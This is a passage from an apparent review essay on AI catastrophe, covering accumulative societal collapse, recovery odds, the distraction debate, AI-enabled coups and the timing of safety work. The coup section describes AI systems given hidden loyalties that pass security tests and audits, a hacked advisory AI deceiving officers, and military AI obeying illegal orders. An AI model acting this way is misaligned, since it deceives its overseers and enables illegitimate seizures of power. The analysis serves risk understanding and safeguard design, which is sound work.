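Kasirzadeh explains the collapse with systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. In this account, the collapse has four stages: a disturbance occurs, it spreads, it is amplified, and the system crosses a threshold.

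A power grid can illustrate all four. Suppose an AI model starts to underestimate the demand for electricity, which is the perturbation. The error spreads when several companies rely on its forecasts and schedule too little maintenance. When a neglected power station fails, the others take over its load, and the strain makes them more likely to fail too, which amplifies the damage. If ten stations can each produce 100 units and normally produce 80, the grid survives two failures, because the other eight can just meet the demand for 800. A third failure crosses the threshold and brings down the rest.

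If the same stations normally produced 90 units each, the second failure would be enough to cause a collapse. Losing the spare capacity would do no visible harm on an ordinary day, but an accident that would otherwise have been manageable would then cause a collapse.

Kasirzadeh applies the same reasoning to the economy, politics and the military. Damage can also amplify itself through a feedback loop, as when a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.

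| | Decisive path | Accumulative path |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the disruption | One superintelligence | Many AI systems, each with local effects |
| How it spreads | Through almost everything at once | Through particular groups of connected institutions |
| How it develops | Accelerates at once in one direction | Builds up as disruptions interact and resilience declines |

Because of these differences, switching off one system in time might prevent a decisive catastrophe, but on the accumulative path, removing any single system would not make society safe.

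### Damage and repair

Societies also repair damage. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises Kasirzadeh for describing only feedback loops that make matters worse, although people have often organised against disruptive technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. The European Union, with its stronger job protection and social security, might also absorb mass layoffs that would cause turmoil elsewhere.

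Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries, and citizens in the 2040 story riot. But their unrest only deepens the crisis, and no election, strike or court ruling in the story repairs any of the harm. Still, resistance does not always repair harm. *Why do we need social singularity?* predicts that people who depend on AI will come into conflict with people who have lost out to it, and that this could become violent.

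The rate of repair can determine whether accumulated damage ends in collapse. Suppose AI adds 5 units of damage to a society each year, the society repairs a fixed share of its existing damage each year, and it collapses if the damage reaches 50. Damage then moves towards the level at which yearly repairs equal new damage, which is 5 divided by the repair rate. The three invented societies below all start with 20 units of damage.

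| Damage repaired each year | Level at which damage would settle | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20 | Damage stays where it is |
| 11% | about 45 | Damage more than doubles, but society survives |
| 8% | 62.5 | Society collapses in the 15th year |

Kasirzadeh expects the capacity for repair to fall as damage accumulates, which is plausible because lost trust makes cooperation harder. But the society would survive if its repair rate fell from 25% to 11% and would collapse if it fell to 8%, and nobody knows how to measure such a rate for a whole country. Kasirzadeh leaves building a quantitative model to future work. She sees "no inherent reason" to think the accumulative path less plausible than the decisive one, but without a model there is little basis for saying how likely either is.

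### Seeing the threshold in advance

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms, and replies that this complexity is an advantage because it reflects how societies really work. It could therefore guide monitoring systems that look for compounding effects and early signs of instability. But this reply doesn't show that anyone could build such a system. Kasirzadeh treats locating the thresholds as beyond the paper's scope, and counts early warning signals among the unsolved problems.

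Some natural systems recover from small disturbances more and more slowly as they approach a tipping point, which gives warning of a collapse. A government could look for the same pattern in society. If cities needed two days to restore services after one cyberattack and five days after a similar one a few years later, their resilience would probably be falling. Tracking recovery times would not help against an attack large enough to cause a collapse while society was still far from the tipping point.

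Political thresholds are harder to detect. *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that revolutions and wars often surprise even the people who take part in them. It cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose best-known example is a crowd of 100 people. The first will riot even if no one else does, the second will join once one person is rioting, the third once two are, and so on, until all 100 are rioting. If the second person instead waits for two rioters, only the first person riots, even though a survey would find almost no difference between the two crowds.

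The point of no return on this path may be impossible to locate beforehand. People could still tell whether they were moving towards it, for example by measuring spare capacity and recovery times. They could act on that without knowing how far away it was.

### Whether a collapse would be permanent

Humanity has recovered from every past collapse of a civilisation, but Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, citing COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide within months. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but not that the damage would last, since world output was above its 2019 level again by 2021.

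To show that accumulated damage from AI could cause an existential catastrophe, someone would have to explain why the harm would spread, why people would fail to stop it and why the survivors would fail to recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats these as separate claims. Evidence for one does not support the next. The survivors could recover without bringing back today's institutions or technology, as long as a viable human future remained possible.

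In the 2025 Guardian interview *‘Self-termination is most likely’*, Luke Kemp, who studies the history of societal collapse, gave three reasons to expect the next collapse to be worse than earlier ones. Elites tend to fight for their position when a society breaks down, and today some of them have nuclear weapons. Most people now depend on global infrastructure and could not go back to farming or hunting, as many people once did. The threats are also worse. Penguin, the publisher of Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse*, describes a future collapse as likely to be "global, swift and irreversible". Kemp's reasons support "global" and "swift" better than "irreversible", because people who cannot farm might starve within a year, but the survivors' descendants would have centuries to learn how.

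The researcher Luisa Rodriguez estimated how long survivors of a collapse would need to industrialise again in a pessimistic case where they lose both industry and agriculture. They would still have seed vaults, books, scrap metal and abandoned machines to learn from, so she expected them to industrialise 3 to 90 times faster than humanity did the first time. Her best guess was 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic estimate was 1,000 to 33,000 years.

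Rodriguez then estimated the chance that a natural disaster would wipe people out before they finished. She put this danger at 1 in 870,000 a year, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. For a recovery that takes T years, the chance of lasting long enough is

(1 − 1/870,000)^T

which is about 99.6% for 3,700 years. Over her whole range of recovery times, she put the odds of recovery at 97% to 99.99%. 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* reports a lower estimate from Rodriguez, roughly 90% to 97%, for a nuclear war and nuclear winter that killed between 90% and 99.99% of people.

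These figures are less reassuring than they look, because the formula assumes that people will eventually recover unless something natural kills them first. It leaves out the possibility that they remain stuck at a low level of technology. An industrial revolution has happened only once, so nobody knows how much luck it took. Rodriguez wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020 and later warned that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. She had come to think stagnation was more likely, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years. A collapse caused by AI might also leave engineered pathogens behind. Even so, anyone who calls a collapse irreversible has to explain what would stop people from recovering over thousands of years, and the perfect storm scenario doesn't address this.

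*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models collapse and recovery by simulating several possible futures over 1,000 years, with 200 runs of each. In a future called "Big Brother", civilisation collapses nearly ten times on average, recovering each time before the next, while in "Golden Age" it never collapses. These results depend on what the modellers assumed about each future, and they are not evidence about AI. But they suggest that accumulated damage could also become existential through repeated collapses, any of which might be final. If each collapse had a 5% chance of being final, ten of them would carry a total risk of about 40%.

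The case that accumulated harms could cause a global disaster is therefore stronger than the case that they could cause an existential catastrophe. Preventing a disaster that would kill billions of people is worth a great deal of effort, whether or not humanity would recover a thousand years later.

### Central control and distributed monitoring

Kasirzadeh concludes that the two paths need different institutions, which governments would run at the same time. For decisive risks, governments would need centralised controls like those they use against the spread of nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict rules for developers and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of oversight bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for dangers to the whole banking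 system.

Sharing information matters because a regulator who oversees one sector may not see the whole danger. An energy regulator might know that most grid operators use a certain AI model, and a banking regulator might know that most banks use it too. They would need to share what they know to learn that one flaw could disable both sectors. Somebody would then need the authority to make the banks or the grid operators switch, and Kasirzadeh says much less about who that would be.

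Preventing the damage at its source would be difficult because people want the technology that causes it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes this point about AI that replaces workers. Few people would support stopping capable AI at the start because it is useful, so most of the work has to come later, in managing how society adopts it and making sure people can still meet their basic needs.

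Many of these later measures are ordinary precautions. Power companies can keep spare transformers and manual controls, hospitals can practise working without computers, and shops can keep accepting cash. These steps would also help in a storm or a conventional cyberattack, and none of them requires solving alignment. Existing measures can prevent a catastrophe on this path, but thousands of organisations would have to pay for protection they may never use.

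### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think that warnings about extinction make these ordinary measures less likely. In a 2023 editorial, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The academic paper *AI and the falling sky* makes a similar case, and argues that technology executives have a conflict of interest when they lead the public debate about the ethics of AI.

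*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, explains how giving priority to extinction risk could weaken efforts against known harms. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, funders have limited money, and people tend to pay attention to whatever others are discussing. Rules written for a future superintelligence may also get in the way of present needs. For example, limits on releasing AI models openly might keep a dangerous system out of circulation, but they could also make it harder to inspect models or prevent monopolies. Richards and colleagues claim that work on known harms, by contrast, does not weaken protection against extinction. They support some research on extinction risk and object only to making it a global priority.

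They also expect people to get plenty of warning. An AI would need humans until mines, power stations and chip factories were fully automated, and each step towards that would be a checkpoint where people could intervene. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) argue in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that checkpoints are unreliable after a superintelligence arrives, because it could manipulate people into giving it what it needed. Such checkpoints would not help on the accumulative path, because society could collapse long before reaching the first one.

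Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that talk of extinction distracts politicians from the present harms of AI. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Companies that want to avoid regulation have usually played down the dangers of their products, as tobacco firms did. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. Their examples show that politicians kept working on present harms, but not whether they would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

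*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the idea with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter, and those in the third rated all three.

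Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of AI to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
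| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The fall of 0.42, the only result that suggests distraction, narrowly missed significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the change in that rating, which would rule out a fall as large as the earlier one. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

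The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence against Richards and colleagues' argument, which is mainly about scarce time and money. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a parliament with time for one AI bill has to choose. In AlphaGalileo's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. To test Richards and colleagues' argument, researchers would have to follow budgets and legislation over several years.

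If the accumulative hypothesis is right, the two sides have less to argue about. Surveillance, manipulation and economic disruption appear in both Richards and colleagues' list of present concerns and Kasirzadeh's perfect storm scenario, so a law against AI surveillance could address both sides' concerns. But someone who thinks a decisive catastrophe is more likely would still want to spend the next grant on alignment, while someone who fears a slow collapse would rather spend it on the power grid.

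## A small group seizing power with AI

A few people could also use AI to take control of a country, and perhaps eventually the world. They could do this with an AI that did exactly what they wanted, whereas a takeover by superintelligence requires an AI with goals of its own. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to attempt it, and that they could succeed even in an established democracy.

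The argument in Forethought's April 2025 report concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, political strategy and hacking. At the time, many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Coups are difficult because the state depends on people, and soldiers and officials can refuse to take part. Gradual disempowerment would erode that dependence. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Even an officer who would go along with a successful coup has little reason to join one that looks certain to fail.

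The more people a plot needs, the harder it is to carry out. If each recruit has an independent 90% chance of cooperating and keeping quiet, the chance that all of them do is about 12% for a plot that needs 20 recruits and about 73% for one that needs three.

Relying on people also makes dictatorships less competent. A general who is good at winning wars is well placed to stage a coup, so dictators have often preferred loyal subordinates to talented ones, as the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) explains in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI could help dictators monitor their subordinates more closely or replace them. A closely monitored army can still mutiny, so only replacing soldiers would free a ruler from needing their cooperation.

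*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes how a ruler who replaced soldiers with AI would come to depend on whoever supplied it. The power to refuse an order might pass from thousands of soldiers to a few engineers and executives. Their power to refuse would offer little protection if they were planning the coup themselves.

### Loyal systems, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

AI could make a coup easier by openly obeying one leader. In one of Forethought's examples, a military facing a dangerous rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. Even if nobody is planning a coup at the time, the robots might later obey an illegal order to carry one out.

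Loyal AI in government offices would be dangerous too. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power and that AI removes them. A government might have the legal authority to examine every opponent's finances but too few staff to do it. AI could do the work, and it would not resign or tell a journalist, as human staff might.

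AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve its official users while working for someone else. The head of an AI company could order the systems that develop new models to build this in, and each generation could pass it on to the next. By the time an army tested a model before buying it, the loyalty might be several generations old, and the model would be trying to pass the test. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) used small-scale test cases and found that outside testing mostly missed the hidden loyalties, while checks of the training data reliably found the examples that had planted them.

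A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) imagines an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to their company's next model and nobody overseeing how they use it. Forethought estimated that by 2030 a single AI project might control the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion workers, if AI used computing power about as efficiently as the human brain. That range is too wide for planning, but even the low figure would give a small group a huge advantage, since it equals about a quarter of the 20 million or so people who work in research and development worldwide.

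### From preparation to seizure

One of Forethought's scenarios combines all of these dangers. In 2030, the American government merges the country's most advanced AI development into a single project and gives its fictional director, Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Once the project's AI can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that obey only him. He fears that Pentagon officials will misuse superintelligence, so he orders these systems to make all their successors secretly loyal to him.

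No outside organisation has AI good enough to detect the hidden loyalty. The new systems pass their security tests, and the military starts using them in drones, tanks and communication networks. When the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

The seizure could take only hours, but the conditions for it take years to develop. Congress could have refused to create a single project, the project's rules could have required several people to approve changes to new models, and the military could have bought from more than one developer. Each decision that helped Reeves had an ordinary justification, such as national security or efficiency, and Forethought's story is possible even if he did not want power at the start. It probably becomes too late to stop him once the military depends on his systems,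 before he gives any illegal orders.

This case therefore combines a sudden catastrophe with a slow build-up, but society does not have to be breaking down beforehand, as it would be on Kasirzadeh's accumulative path. People might trust their institutions and be pleased with the new technology until the day of the coup. As with a takeover by AI itself, most of the protection has to come from preventing it.

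AI could also enable a coup without robots. In another scenario, most officers rely on the same AI for strategic advice. Conspirators hack it to tell them all at once that a coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. Each officer then gives up, even though they would otherwise have resisted together. Elected leaders could also gradually dismantle checks on their power. In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar emphasized gradual routes like this more than deliberate coups.

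### When a dictatorship would be permanent

A successful coup is not necessarily an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that concentrated power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment also has to explain why the usual ways of correcting abuses would fail. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* similarly reserves its term for power that severely disempowers most people and "becomes structurally entrenched".

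AI could weaken several of the things that have ended dictatorships in the past.

| What can end a dictatorship | How AI could prevent it |
|---|---|
| The ruler dies | AI systems continue to pursue the ruler's goals |
| Powerful supporters turn against the ruler | AI systems replace the supporters |
| People strike or rebel | AI systems do the work and police the streets |
| Other countries intervene | A large lead in AI lets the regime dominate them |

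The dictatorship might be terrible but would probably be reversible if other countries remained strong enough to intervene, or if the regime still needed its own people. A coup in a country far behind in AI would lead to this kind of dictatorship. Forethought is most worried about a coup in the country leading in AI, because the new rulers might eventually control the rest of the world as well. It identified the leading country as the United States in 2025 and possibly China in future.

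A very stable regime could still be temporary. With a constant 5% chance of losing power each year, a dictatorship has an even chance of ending within about 14 years. If the yearly chance were only 0.1%, reaching even odds would take almost 700 years, but the regime would still end eventually. To last indefinitely, it would have to keep reducing the chance towards zero. It could do this if its AI kept improving and it stopped anyone else from building AI.

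*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a small lead could be enough for one country to dominate others if growth kept accelerating. Suppose two countries are on the same path, with one six months ahead. If their economies kept doubling every year, the leader's would stay about 1.4 times as large, and the other country would remain a serious rival. But if growth sped up until they doubled every month, the same six-month lead would make the leader's economy 64 times as large. The leader could then use this temporary advantage to claim unexploited resources, and so make it permanent.

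Even a permanent dictatorship might not count as an existential catastrophe under Greaves's definition if the ruler allowed people to flourish. But nobody could correct the ruler's mistakes or choose a better successor.

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. If there is a 50% chance that both conditions hold, the estimate implies a risk of about 11.5% from this kind of takeover. The figures come from personal judgements and a simple model built on them, so they are most useful for comparing routes. Most of the risk involves a head of government, and the two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with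 a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points, mainly because their own government could notice and stop them.

### Safeguards and who could adopt them

Forethought recommends having safeguards in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup. Existing organisations could start work on all of the main safeguards.

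| Danger | Safeguard | Who could start now |
|---|---|---|
| AI obeys a leader's illegal orders | Train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups | AI companies, and governments through their contracts |
| One person commands too many military AI systems | Divide command among officers, or require several officials to approve orders | Defence ministries and legislatures |
| AI has a hidden loyalty | Give auditors access to models, training data and code, and buy from several developers | AI companies, auditors and armed forces |
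| A few people keep the best AI for themselves | Disclose new capabilities and share access with employees, auditors and lawmakers from all major parties | AI companies and legislatures |
| Someone hacks military AI | Use the most capable AI to find and fix weaknesses first | AI companies and armed forces |
| Someone secretly builds an army | Inspect automated factories that could switch to making weapons | Governments |

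Many of these measures are meant to restrain the same people who are best placed to remove them. Forethought accepts this but still expects the measures to help, because many potential plotters would act only if they had an easy opportunity. Powerful people also have a reason to support safeguards while none of them knows who would be in a position to seize power.

Forethought adds that a government cannot change the terms of its contracts with AI companies without the companies' agreement. This protects against a president acting alone, but not against a president and a company working together, which nonplus estimates is one of the two largest routes to a seizure of power. Legislatures, courts and auditors would therefore need their own access to information and to capable AI. Hadshar also favours giving several branches of government access to the best systems.

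*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* points out that dividing power protects against a coup only if no single alliance can block every way of reversing one. A country might rely on judges to declare a coup illegal, lawmakers to cut off its funding and soldiers to refuse orders. If they all communicated through one company's AI, whoever controlled that company could obstruct them all.

Voluntary commitments have similar limits. On 29 September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the commitment recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' boards, with no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. An independent board could restrain a chief executive, but the commitment would do little if the board was loyal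 to that executive.

### Slow armies and rival powers

Armed forces might adopt AI too slowly for any of this to happen soon. Jake Steckler, a researcher who commanded an Army aviation company, was responsible for about $400 million worth of equipment, including helicopters and drones. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), Steckler writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with control of the internet and the power grid. Most American weapons are under guard, disconnected from the internet and operated by people. The American nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks, a technology from the 1970s, until 2019.

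Steckler describes obstacles to a takeover by AI itself, but they would also hinder a person who tried to seize the military by hacking it or secretly programming its equipment to obey them. They would be less of a problem for a head of state, who already has legal authority over the armed forces and may be able to order changes.

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes eight kinds of barrier, from technical problems to bureaucracy. The Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test, and drones still need human pilots. A total war against a country as powerful as China would reduce most of the barriers, though industry would still need time to produce autonomous drones in large numbers. War would also pressure officials to skip safety checks, so safeguards might be weakest when adoption is fastest.

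A coup does not require automating the whole military. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough in the past when they could stop other forces from intervening. Software also spreads much faster than weapons. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026) reports that the American military's generative AI platform reached 1.7 million users, more than 42% of the defence workforce, in about six months. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that American commanders used Anthropic's Claude to help generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. These figures make it more plausible that officers could all come to depend on AI advice, though they do not suggest that robots will soon replace soldiers.

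Another objection is that a small group would face too many rivals to seize power. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026), Ajeya Cotra judged that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another in the relevant capabilities. Rivals this close could check each other's models for hidden loyalties and supply competing systems to the military.

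Rival AI companies would provide much less protection if a lead of a few months came to mean a 64-fold advantage, or if a government merged them. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named one company dominating all its rivals as one of three possible endgames for superintelligence. His remark suggests that people who run AI companies are familiar with the idea, but it is not evidence that this outcome is likely.

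### How protection against AI can concentrate power

Some measures against a takeover by AI would make a takeover by people easier. A single national project could reduce racing between companies, spend more on safety and protect its models better from theft, but it would leave nobody outside the project with the expertise to check its work. Forethought recommends avoiding centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. For example, if centralisation cut the risk of takeover by AI from 10% to 6% but raised the risk of a permanent coup from 2% to 7%, it would do more harm than good. Nobody has reliable figures for either effect.

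Making AI more obedient involves a similar trade-off. Forethought wants military AI to refuse some orders even when a commander insists that they are legal, but such an AI is harder to control if its judgement is bad. Forethought also suggests an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement. Whoever controlled the switch could stop a coup, but could also disable the forces defending the government. A committee could decide what the AI's rules mean in difficult cases, but if every system deferred to the committee, its members could stage a coup.

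An AI project could instead share dangerous capabilities with several trusted organisations, without releasing them to everyone. For example, companies could give hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems, and several government bodies could oversee weapons research. Forethought thinks most strategic and political advice could be available to the public, because it is less dangerous when everyone has it.

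Limiting what anyone may build is more compatible with spreading power than choosing one project to build superintelligence. The director of the only permitted project gains a superintelligence, while an inspector who stops a company from training a dangerous model does not. An inspector could still favour an ally by ignoring violations at the ally's company, so inspections would need oversight from people who do not answer to the same leader as the inspectors.

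## Whether to prepare for early or late danger

Protections against these dangers take anywhere from weeks to decades to put in place. An AI company can add a monitor within a month, but a treaty or a new field of research may need ten years. Anyone with a limited budget therefore has to decide how far ahead to plan. The obvious answer is to prepare for the date that seems most likely.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argued that preparing for early danger may be worth more than preparing for late danger, even if early danger is unlikely. If a danger is fifty years away, many other people will have time to work on it, probably with more money and a clearer idea of the problem. If it is ten years away, only people who are already around can do anything about it, so one extra year of research is a much larger share of all the research done in time.

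Cotton-Barratt applied this to roughly human-level AI. "Soon" meant within 20 years (by about 2035), and "later" meant the 50 years after that. Almost everyone at the time thought later was much more likely. The inputs are more than ten years old, so the results illustrate the argument and are not advice for today.

### Comparing a year of work on each danger

Nobody knows how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. It might take a hundred researcher-years or a hundred thousand. When the difficulty is this uncertain, Cotton-Barratt expects each doubling of the total work to add about the same chance of success. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years would then help as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so an extra researcher-year is worth ten times as much when the total is 100 as when it is 1,000. In general, the value of an extra researcher-year is proportional to 1/r, where r is the total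 work people will do before they need a solution.

An extra year also matters only if the danger arrives in the period it was meant for, which has probability p. And work that people do too early may turn out to be beside the point, so Cotton-Barratt multiplies by its relevance, n. The value of an extra year is therefore proportional to p × n ÷ r. With S for soon and L for later, dividing one value by the other gives

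v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The last ratio is inverted because more work by other people makes an extra year less valuable. Eight researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the probabilities, and five estimated each of the other inputs.

| Input | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon ÷ later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of work done now, soon ÷ later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
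| Total work before the deadline, later ÷ soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work done so far, later ÷ soon | 3 | 1 to 10 |

Multiplying the medians (0.22 × 1.5 × 10) gives about 3.3, so an extra year of work on early AI was worth about three times as much as an extra year on late AI, even though late AI was four to five times as likely.

This calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted that, and built another model with the opposite assumption. In this one, work attracts more work, so the total grows exponentially, and anyone who raises it by 1% today leaves it 1% higher from then on. Because success depends on proportional increases, that extra 1% is worth the same whether the deadline is in 2030 or 2080. The cost of adding 1% does differ, since it takes more effort where people have already done more. If h is the work done so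 far, the formula becomes

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The medians now give 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, so work on late AI would be about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI.

Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models. He concluded that neither kind of work was several orders of magnitude better than the other, and tentatively that early AI deserved more attention than it was getting. The estimates vary too widely to support a much stronger conclusion. The original model gives 0.12 with the lowest figure for every input and 153 with the highest. Few people would hold all the extreme views at once, but Cotton-Barratt noted that replacing one researcher's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion. A different rate of diminishing returns could also reverse it.

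### The same formula with a current forecast

The probability has changed more visibly than the other inputs. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 about AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that such AI would exist by 2100. Assuming it does, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

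Drawing straight lines between those dates gives about 41% for the 20 years to 2046 and about 56% for the 50 years after that. The ratio of these probabilities is about 0.7, up from 0.22 in 2015. Purely as an illustration, the original model with its other medians unchanged gives 0.7 × 1.5 × 10, or about 10.

The true figure could be much lower, because the other medians are out of date too. Many more people now work on AI safety, and a lot of them expect advanced AI soon. If the late danger will receive only three times as much work as the early one, the figure falls from 10 to about 3. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive also differ widely. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, while Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that faster AI research is not evidence that superintelligence would soon follow.

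Cotton-Barratt's argument was most useful when early arrival seemed unlikely. Someone who thinks early arrival is about as likely as late arrival already has an ordinary reason to prepare for it. Within the next twenty years, the harder choice now is between work that produces results in one or two years and work that needs ten.

### Building capacity first

Ord (2014) had argued for patience the year before, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, because distant dangers are hard to foresee. A researcher might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learn that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that the industry would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

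Other kinds of work are more valuable the earlier people do them. A field's direction is easier to change while the field is small, and a researcher who learns a skill early has more years to use it. Recruitment can compound, and Ord thought an hour spent on it early could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Money, influence and trained people are also useful whatever the danger turns out to be. Ord therefore recommended building capacity over the following decade and leaving most direct research until later.

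Ord accepted some exceptions. Some research has to be done in sequence, like building the floors of a skyscraper, and starting late leaves too little time for all the stages. A field also needs some early results to win academic respect and attract recruits, and a movement that only talked about future research would struggle to survive.

Both arguments fit into one calculation. Suppose a researcher can spend a year either on direct work, which helps only if the danger comes early, or on recruitment, which produces ten years of work if the danger comes late. Suppose also that ten times as much work will go into the late danger, so a year of work on it is worth 1 unit, compared with 10 for the early danger. With a 20% chance of early danger, direct work has an expected value of 0.2 × 10, or 2, and recruitment has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 × 1, or 8. The two are equal at a 50% chance, and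 above that direct work is worth more.

When Ord wrote, surveys of experts suggested that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, written twelve years later, his median date for AI that could take over the world is 2038, with a 1 in 5 chance that it arrives within five years and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. A book that needs five years to have an effect would therefore have a 1 in 5 chance of coming too late, which would reduce its expected value by about 20%. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin 2026), Ord put the loss for a five-year project at 20% or even 50%, which is small if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative.

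That estimate covers only the chance of being too late, and leaves out Cotton-Barratt's point that a year of work may be worth more in a future where few people had time to prepare. Ord acknowledges this as a separate, sometimes larger advantage of direct work now. He thinks governments give far too little attention to the possibility that AI arrives early, and that people who already work on AI safety may now focus on it too much. He suggests that individuals can specialise, as long as somebody is preparing for each plausible date.

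Donors face a similar choice, because money they save can earn a return. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who divides spending between safety research and influence over AI developers. If human-level AI was likely to arrive around 2030 and safety was hard, the best plan was to spend about 35% of the money a year during the 2020s. If the likely date was 2050, the figure dropped below 10%. They estimated actual spending at 3% at most. The percentages rest on their own guesses about diminishing returns, which they held constant over time, and they said the model handled other people's research poorly. The finding that funders should spend faster when AI is likely to arrive sooner is more believable than the exact percentages. In the toy model in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, it is also better to save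 while AI is distant and spend as it gets closer, but spending peaks at only about 3% a year.

### Which future is worth most to protect

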